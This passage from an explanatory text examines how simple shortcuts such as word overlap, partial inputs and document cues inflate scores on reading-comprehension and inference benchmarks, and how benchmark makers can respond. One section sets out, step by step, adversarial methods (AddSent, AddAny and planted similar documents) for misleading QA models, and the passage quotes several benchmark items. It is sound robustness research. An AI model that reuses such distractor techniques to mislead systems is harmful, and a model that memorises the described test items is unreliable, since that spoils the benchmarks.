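| Paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
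| Error in linking names and pronouns | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

In one exact-match question, an expert says that one party is clearly "leaning toward" another, and the article contains the same words around the answer. In a paraphrase question, a man understands why a player will skip his tournament, while the article quotes him as saying that the player had called to tell him he wouldn't be playing. A partial clue is weaker, as in a question that asks for the title of a book that became a television film. The article only quotes the author as saying that his work, which the article names, "is not a religious book".

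The network answered eight more questions correctly than the classifier. It got ten more right among those involving paraphrases or partial clues, and two fewer among the faulty and very hard ones. This fits the idea that neural networks are better at recognising when differently worded sentences mean the same thing. The classifier can only connect "won't play" with "wouldn't be playing" through the words around them.

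On the 75 sound questions, the classifier scored 80% and the network 93%. A system that answered all 75 correctly, and got as many of the other 25 right by luck as the network did, would score 79% overall. If 79% is the ceiling, the Impatient Reader closes 46% of the gap between the word-distance baseline and that ceiling.

The hand check showed that CNN mostly tests whether a system can find a relevant sentence and recognise a rewording of it. Even allowing for the small sample, questions that need several sentences are unlikely to make up more than about 7% of the set. A score near the ceiling shows that a system can match sentences in this way, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system can connect facts across an article. Chen and colleagues saw little room for more sophisticated methods to improve results, and thought that most of the remaining errors came from how Hermann and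 colleagues had prepared the data.

They still considered the questions valuable for training. CNN and the Daily Mail together provide over 1.2 million training questions, far more than people could write by hand. A network can learn to recognise paraphrases from these questions even if some are faulty. They proposed using the data, and models trained on it, to help with harder reading tasks that have fewer labelled examples.

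### Do models use the shortcut?

The classifier answers about two-thirds of the CNN questions using only simple cues, but a neural network with a similar score may not use the same cues. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change a cue without changing the right answer and see whether the network's answer changes.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether SQuAD systems relied on Weissenborn and colleagues' heuristic by adding a sentence to each passage. The added sentence contained a phrase of the right type near words from the question but did not answer the question. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps.

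1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

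Each question has up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries them all on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, while AddOneSent, a milder variant, picks one at random. The table shows F1 scores on 1,000 questions from the development set.

| Reader | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| BiDAF (one network) | 75.5% | 45.7% | 34.3% |
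| Logistic regression | 50.4% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| People | 92.6% | 89.2% | 79.5% |

The systems lost an average of 29 points on AddOneSent, while people lost about three. People lost more on AddSent, mostly because it keeps the worst of several attempts, and people who answer the same question several times will occasionally slip. The systems lost about half their score on average under AddSent, and so did Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression. The newer networks scored much higher than the regression on ordinary passages but were hardly more robust to the added sentence.

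Jia and Liang then looked at questions that four of the networks had answered exactly right before the change and wrong after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the network chose words from the added sentence. Humans did so in only 27.3% of their corresponding errors.

Two other patterns point to word matching. The networks were more likely to stay correct if the passage repeated a run of words from the question. For an ensemble of BiDAF networks, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a four-word run with the original passage, against 21.0% of those it began to get wrong. The networks also did better on short questions. AddSent has to change at least one word, which removes a larger share of the overlap when the question is short.

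The toy passage shows why an added sentence is less likely to mislead a system when the question repeats the passage's wording. If someone adds "Dora gave Ken the kite", the question "Who gave Ben a kite?" still shares three words with "Ann gave Ben the kite" and only two with the new sentence. But if the passage had said "Ann bought Ben the kite", both sentences would share two words with the question, and a word-matching program would have to guess between Ann and Dora.

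These results are strong evidence that the networks relied on word overlap, but the networks may also have used better cues and still given overlap too much weight.

In a harsher test called AddAny, Jia and Liang used a search program to assemble ten words, many of them from the question, into whatever sequence lowered a network's score most, even if it was ungrammatical. The average F1 of the four networks fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. But these sequences were much less effective against networks other than the one used in the search, so AddAny partly measures the weaknesses of one particular network.

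### How later models cope with distractors

Larger language models score much higher when the original distracting sentences are added. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports F1 scores of 65.7% on AddSent and 74.3% on AddOneSent for BERT-base. DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model of the same family, scored 86.5% and 89.1%, which is above the human score on AddSent and equal to it on AddOneSent.

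A high score on a known set of distractors can be misleading, however, if the model has trained on similar ones. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with added distractor sentences, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, barely more than the original model's 34.3%. It had apparently learned the shortcut of ignoring the last sentence and certain fake answers.

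The same caution applies to *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026). Its ELECTRA-base model matched the key exactly on 85.5% of ordinary SQuAD questions but on only 68.9% of AddSent questions. After training on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples, it scored 90.0% and 88.4%. But the AddSent test uses questions from SQuAD's development set, so the extra training may have included some of the test questions. That would also help explain why the score on ordinary passages rose. A test with the distractors in a new position, like Jia and Liang's, would better show what the model had learned.

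Current language models can still be vulnerable to new distractors. For *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests, including MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts.

| Model on MuSiQue | No addition | Random document | Document written to resemble the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
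| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model, lost almost no points with a random document but many with a similar one. The other two models lost 11 points even with a random document. Lee and colleagues had a language model write the similar documents and removed any that helped with the question. The drops with similar documents are harder to interpret than Jia and Liang's, because a generated document may state a wrong answer as fact. Even a careful reader would then have to decide which text to believe, and only human scores on the same material could show how often this happens.

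The evidence from other tests is mixed. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points with four misleading paragraphs added. But *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that most of the open models still reasoned correctly with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt. Irrelevant text seems to matter most when it competes with the information the model needs.

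*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested this idea on five small open models. Similar distractors lowered accuracy on mathematics and especially on analogies, where each distractor suggests a rival rule. They lowered accuracy only a little on questions about a chain of events, because the names in the question identified the right chain. When the researchers replaced one explicit detail in such a chain with something the model had to infer, average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 54.4%. This drop would make sense if the models had been matching names, although the extra inference also makes the questions harder.

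Ordinary edits to a passage can expose a weakness, as distractors can. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced reading-test passages with versions that Wikipedia editors had changed. Although the edits were not made to fool models, some language models lost accuracy, with drops of up to 28%.

### Shortcuts that a low baseline can miss

A low baseline score may mean only that the baseline was a bad choice, as with the sliding window's 0.6% on CNN. Even a well-built baseline can miss a shortcut if it uses only part of the item.

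In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this with SNLI, a test of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The system has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence, and the two words together gave away the answer:

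| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C in the premise | contradicts | follows | neither |
| E in the premise | neither | contradicts | follows |

Every row and column contains each answer once, so a model that sees only the code word in the premise, or only the one in the hypothesis, cannot beat chance. A model that sees both can memorise the nine combinations and get every item right without understanding English.

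Real data can have milder versions of this problem. A BERT model trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise to its input raised the score to 74.6%. The increase equals 15% of the items the first model got wrong, which others would have called hard.

One of these items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the extra word is "camera". The model with the extra word correctly labeled the sentences a contradiction. In the training data, children in sentences that end with "camera" tend to be smiling. It is reasonable to guess that a child in a photograph is smiling, but the word "camera" doesn't establish that this boy is. A model with the whole premise could make the same guess without working out how the two sentences are related.

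SQuAD has a similar problem. It did well in Kaushik and Lipton's partial-input tests, but the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to its passages lowered the scores of all 16 systems they tested.

Each baseline tests for one possible shortcut, and nobody can list them all. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* gives the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the whole item, soon solved it easily. Even when a test's baselines score poorly, a better model may still find another shortcut.

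### Questions that allow more than one route

A system may understand the text even if a simple baseline scores high on the same questions. The classifier and the network both answered all 13 exact-match CNN questions correctly, and a careful human reader probably would too. Correct answers to these questions therefore cannot show which of the three understood the article.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied this problem with current language models. Their main experiments concern inference between sentence pairs, not reading comprehension. They removed all the nouns from each pair, which leaves many items that people find difficult or impossible to judge, and measured how much of its performance each model kept:

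R = (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance).

R is the headroom formula with chance as the floor and the model's normal score as the ceiling. On MNLI, a widely used inference test with three possible answers, chance is 33.3% and Qwen3.8-27B normally scores 88.9%. Its R of 63% means that it still gets about 68% right without the nouns.

| Model | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
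| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 43% | 38% |

ANLI is a newer test whose writers tried to fool strong models, so it has fewer obvious cues. Every model that answers directly kept much more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Grok 4.7 was the exception, but it answered only 400 items per task.

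The evidence does not support the explanation that the models memorised MNLI, although it has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public training collection and found the premises of 21% of MNLI items, compared with over 70% in two of ANLI's three parts. The models also coped no better with the removal of nouns on items whose text occurred in the collection than on other items.

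To rule out memorization more directly, they made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the answers. Some items imitated MNLI's style, including its typical cues, and others avoided the best-known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. The table gives the range across the models tested. The last two columns show how much of their above-chance performance the models kept.

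| New items | Normal score | Without nouns | Only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI style, 168 items | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the usual cues, 148 items | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

When the researchers removed the nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the items in MNLI's style, although it could not have been trained on any of them. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the advantage reversed, as one would expect if the models were using those words as cues.

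But the models also scored at least 93% on complete items without the usual cues, so they can evidently draw the inference without the shortcut, even though they can exploit it when it is there. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". Understanding the two sentences is sufficient for a high score on MNLI but not necessary.

Most of the new items had only one volunteer to check them. The hypotheses without the usual cues were also longer, so the two sets differ in more than their cues. The new items may also contain unnoticed cues. The high scores on complete items are therefore good evidence that the models do not depend on the known shortcuts, but not proof that they use none.

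Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also ran a test closer to reading comprehension, using 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. A simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the questions contained no obvious cue. But the language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, most likely because they had already learned the biology in training. A low question-only score from a simple classifier on BioASQ therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model needs the passage.

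## What to do when simple methods solve part of a benchmark

When simple methods solve part of a benchmark, its makers can restrict how people write the questions, delete the questions that the methods solve, score those questions separately, or publish how closely the questions match the passages. All four options have drawbacks, and none removes every shortcut.

### Restricting how people write questions

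In an early example of a restriction, MC500's entry form accepted a question only if the right option was missing from the story or at least two wrong options also appeared there. Richardson and colleagues allowed missing answers because some answers have to be worked out, such as how many candies Susan ate in total.

The form ignored stop words and word endings, and counted an option as present if the story contained at least half of its remaining words, rounded down. Taken literally, this rule counts every one-word option as present, because half of one rounds down to zero. It would then accept the question about the dog's name that it was supposed to block, so the program presumably required at least one match.

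The corrected version of the sliding window with distance scores 68.0% on MC160's test questions, which workers wrote without the rule, and 59.9% on MC500's. People scored 97.7% and 96.9%. MC500 is harder for the program but only slightly harder for people, which is the effect a good restriction should have.

The rule may not be the only reason, however. Richardson and colleagues wrote the baseline without looking at MC500 and tuned it on MC160 questions. Before collecting MC500, they also began requiring writers to pass a grammar test, stopped showing them a sample story, and gave them a list of random nouns to make their stories more varied. To isolate the rule's effect, one would have to collect two sets of questions in the same way, except that the form would enforce the rule for only one set.

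Even with the rule, the baseline scores more than twice chance. One MC500 question asks what James the turtle pulled off the shelves in the grocery store, and the options are pudding, fries, food and splinters. All four appear in the story, so checking which ones are present doesn't help. But only "pudding" is right next to "off the shelves", so the sliding window finds it easily.

A restriction makes the writers' work harder and blocks only the cues someone has thought of. Richardson and colleagues also suggested running existing programs while a worker writes, so that the form could reject any question the programs answer too easily. This would catch cues nobody had listed, but only those the chosen programs can use.

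### Deleting questions that simple rules solve

When software generates the questions, benchmark builders have no writers to instruct, but they usually have enough questions to delete some. For *Who did What*, Onishi and colleagues deleted questions until four simple rules did no better than guessing.

1. Run the four rules on every question.
2. Sort the questions into 16 groups according to which of the rules answer them correctly.
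3. Choose what share of each group to keep, so that no rule scores above chance on the remaining questions and as many questions as possible remain.

With a single rule, the calculation is short. Choosing the most frequent person is right on 610 of every 1,000 questions, and chance is 32%. If all 390 questions that the rule gets wrong stay in, the number x of solved questions that can also stay satisfies

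x / (x + 390) = 0.32,

so x is about 184. The filter deletes the other 426, or 43% of the whole set. Bringing all four rules down to chance cost 49.9% of the questions, only about seven points more, because the rules often solve the same ones.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person named in the passage | 60% | 32% |
| Most frequent person in the passage | 61% | 33% |
| 5-gram model | 53% | 33% |
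| Most common last name in a news archive | 43% | 32% |
| Random choice | 32% | 32% |

Onishi and colleagues chose the questions to produce the scores in the last column, so those scores are not evidence that the questions are hard. Only a method that was not used in the filtering can test that. The sliding window with distance scored 51% on the filtered test questions, and a neural network that was given the passage without the question also scored above 50%. The baseline is therefore at least 51%, not 33%. The Attention Sum Reader scored 57%, which is 24 points above the rules in the table but only six above the sliding window.

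A filter can also create a cue. If every question has three candidates and the makers delete all the questions that the most-frequent-person rule gets right, the most frequent person is never the answer. A program can then rule that person out and guess between the other two, which makes it right half the time instead of a third. Onishi and colleagues avoided this by aiming to reduce the rules' accuracy to chance instead of zero, although a combination of rules might still beat chance even if no single rule does.

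Deleting questions also leaves fewer for training. Onishi and colleagues therefore released a second, less strictly filtered training set, with about 186,000 questions instead of 128,000. The four neural networks they trained on it scored one to three points higher on the same test questions than when trained on the smaller set.

### A cue that survived the filter

WikiHop shows how much a filter can miss. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced it to test whether a system can combine facts from several texts. Each question is an incomplete fact, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai. The system gets the opening paragraphs of about 14 Wikipedia articles and a list of about 20 candidate answers. It can find the answer, India, by combining a paragraph that places the gardens in Mumbai with another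 that places Mumbai in India.

Software collected the articles by following links, which left a strong cue to the answer. If the article on London was supplied, for example, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the question. Welbl and colleagues built a baseline called document-cue to exploit this. For each supplied article and candidate answer, it counts the training questions in which that article was present and that candidate was correct, then picks the candidate with the highest count. It scored 74.6% without using the question or the text of the articles.

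They then deleted every question that had an article-candidate pair with a count above 20.

| Baseline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Document-cue | 74.6% | 36.7% |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 41.2% | 38.8% |
| Keyword search | 43.8% | 25.6% |
| Training questions | 527,773 | 43,738 |

The filter halved the document-cue score but removed 92% of the training questions. It hardly affected the second baseline, which always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as questions about a country. That baseline is now the strongest of the three, so its score is the one to beat. BiDAF, the better of the two neural networks that Welbl and colleagues tested, scored 42.9%, only four points above it.

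Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, later found a much stronger cue. They trained a small network on only the questions and candidates, and it scored 59.7% on the filtered development questions. Three published systems that also read the articles scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Often only a few candidates are of the right kind. For example, one question asks for a person's employer, and the only organisation on the list that could employ him is a university in Mexico. Chen and Durrett did not test the unfiltered questions, so it is unclear whether the filter weakened or strengthened this cue.

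Welbl and colleagues also tried replacing the candidates with random markers, much as Hermann and colleagues anonymised the news questions. This lowered the most-common-answer baseline to 12.0%, close to chance, without removing any questions. BiDAF rose to 54.5%, probably in part because a single marker is easier to select than a name of several words.

For benchmarks of this kind, Chen and Durrett also recommend running a model that cannot do what the benchmark is supposed to require. Their model scores each sentence separately, so it cannot combine facts from two sentences. It still found a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of questions in WikiHop and 57.2% in HotpotQA, another benchmark meant to require several facts. Picking a sentence at random would succeed about 6% of the time.

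One HotpotQA question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. A reader is supposed to learn first that the company is the Oberoi Group. But the sentence with the answer says that the Oberoi Group "is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which shares so many words with the question that the first step is unnecessary. Checking for this kind of word overlap slightly overstates how much a simple method can solve, because finding the right sentence is easier than picking the answer out of it.

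### Scoring easy and hard questions separately

Instead of deleting questions, researchers can sort them into an easy and a hard part and report a score for each. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, did this for 12 benchmarks. A question counted as hard if it met both of these conditions:

1. A neural network given only the first two words of the question got no credit for its answer.
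2. The right answer was not in the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

The first condition identifies questions such as "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer.

The table compares the networks' scores on all questions with their scores on the hard part. The first four rows give F1 scores and the last three give accuracy.

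| Benchmark | Share of questions that are hard | All questions | Hard questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 15.7% | 77.2% | 45.2% | – |
| NewsQA | 30.0% | 56.4% | 40.9% | – |
| TriviaQA | 59.8% | 49.3% | 32.5% | – |
| WikiHop | 36.9% | 49.3% | 2.6% | – |
| RACE | 58.8% | 42.7% | 23.5% | 25% |
| MCTest | 62.4% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 25% |
| MCScript | 27.1% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 50% |

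Sugawara and colleagues conclude that people may have overestimated these systems. But the size of the drops is misleading, because the same kind of network was used both to select the hard questions and to answer them. On MCTest, it scored 33.9% with two words of the question and 34.3% with all of them, so it was hardly using the rest. Removing the questions it answered correctly with two words left mostly questions it would get wrong anyway, which is why it scored 4.3% on the remaining questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The same problem explains most of the drop on WikiHop.

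The second condition gives cleaner evidence because it does not depend on a network's answers. On SQuAD, BiDAF had an F1 of 80.6% when the answer was in the best-matching sentence and 66.4% when it was not. On TriviaQA, the scores were 65.1% and 45.2%. On RACE, however, the network did slightly better when the answer was elsewhere.

Sugawara and colleagues also read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each benchmark. Among the sound SQuAD questions, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, while background knowledge was necessary for 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones. They found the same pattern in 10 of the 12 benchmarks, so the split tends to separate questions by the skill they need.

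But splitting a benchmark into easy and hard parts also concentrates faulty questions in the hard part. Of the 30 hard WikiHop questions, 13 had no answer that a reader could reasonably find in the articles, six were ambiguous and one had only one plausible candidate. The other ten were sound. A system that scores poorly on the hard part may therefore be failing at questions that nobody could answer, so the hard part needs its own estimate of the highest achievable score.

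Sugawara and colleagues did not want anyone to use the hard questions as a new benchmark, since deleting the easy ones could introduce new biases. The full set remains available, so anyone can split it again when they find a new shortcut. It is best to make the split with a different model from the one being tested.

### Measuring and publishing the overlap

Benchmark makers can also remove questions that share too much wording with their passages and publish the rest. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) had a language model write questions about 200 long Wikipedia articles to test search systems. A program rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with the text containing its answer or scored above 0.35 on ROUGE-L against that text. The language model then reworded each remaining question, and the new version had to pass the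 same check.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the two texts have q and s words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (q + s).

"Who gave Ben a kite" and "Ann gave Ben the kite" share three words in the same order, "gave Ben kite". Their ROUGE-L score is twice that number divided by their total of ten words, or 0.6, so the program would reject the question. The limit is much weaker for long texts, because a ten-word question cannot score above 20/110, or 0.18, against a 100-word text, even if all its words occur there in order. A low ROUGE-L score can therefore mean only that the text is long.

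A keyword search is a more direct test. Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran BM25, which ranked the right piece of text first for 36.3% of the questions. They take this as a sign that matching words does not trivially solve the benchmark. That is fair, though 36.3% is far above chance, since the articles contain more than 2,000 pieces. On QASPER, a collection of readers' questions about research papers, BM25 ranked the right piece first for only 22.7%. The two collections differ in size and subject, so the comparison does not show whether the filter worked, only that questions can pass a strict overlap filter and still be easier for keyword search than questions that people asked naturally.

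A looser limit on word overlap is less effective against simple methods. When Onishi and colleagues chose passages for *Who did What*, they excluded articles with a sentence that shared more than 78% of its words with the question, and articles that repeated the five words before or after the gap. The sliding window with distance still reached 51% accuracy.

*NoLiMa* takes the idea furthest by removing nearly all the overlap. One of its hidden sentences says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat Brandade. Connecting the two requires knowing that Brandade contains fish and that vegans do not eat fish. *NoLiMa* tested 13 language models that were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens. They did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, so the questions themselves were not too hard. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half as high as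 they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Newer models do much better. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to texts of up to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens. The one-step version of a question mentions fish-based meals, and the two-step version names a dish such as Brandade. Each model answered 16 questions of each kind.

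| Model, at a million characters | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Part of the improvement may come from the adaptation, which uses only some of the original hidden sentences. GPT-4o got 29 of the 32 questions right at 200,000 characters (about 50,000 tokens), much better than its 69.7% on the original test at 32,000 tokens. Still, GPT-5's near-perfect score at a million characters shows that a current model can find a fact in a very long text even when the question and the fact share almost no words.

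Matching methods do badly on the same material. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the lines of each text by embedding similarity to the question. For two-step questions in the longest texts, the search had to return over 202,000 of the million characters to reliably include the evidence. Publishing this figure with the models' scores shows that the models were not simply finding the most similar line.

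Removing the overlap makes the questions less natural. People often reuse a text's words when they ask about it, and a benchmark without any overlap leaves out that part of ordinary reading. It may also test background knowledge, since a model whose training data never mentioned Brandade cannot answer the question however well it reads.

### What to report

Whichever response its makers choose, a benchmark's report should state four things. The examples are from *Who did What*.

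1. **The chance level.** It should come from the actual candidate lists. The questions have 3.4 candidates on average, which suggests 29%, but many have only two, so chance is 32%.
2. **The score of every simple baseline.** This includes baselines that played no part in any filtering, such as the sliding window with distance at 51%. If there was a filter, the report should give scores from before and after it.
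3. **The ceiling and how the makers estimated it.** Two people scored 84% on a sample of 100 questions, which leaves a margin of about seven points either way.
4. **Each system's score on the questions that the best simple baseline misses.** These questions also need their own ceiling, because more of them may be faulty.

Overall scores don't show how well a model does on the questions a simple method missed. On *Who did What*, Chen and colleagues' network scores 13 points higher than the window baseline, which missed 49 of every 100 questions. The network could have solved as few as 13 of those 49, or all of them. If the benchmark's makers publish each baseline's answer to every question, anyone can calculate the true number.
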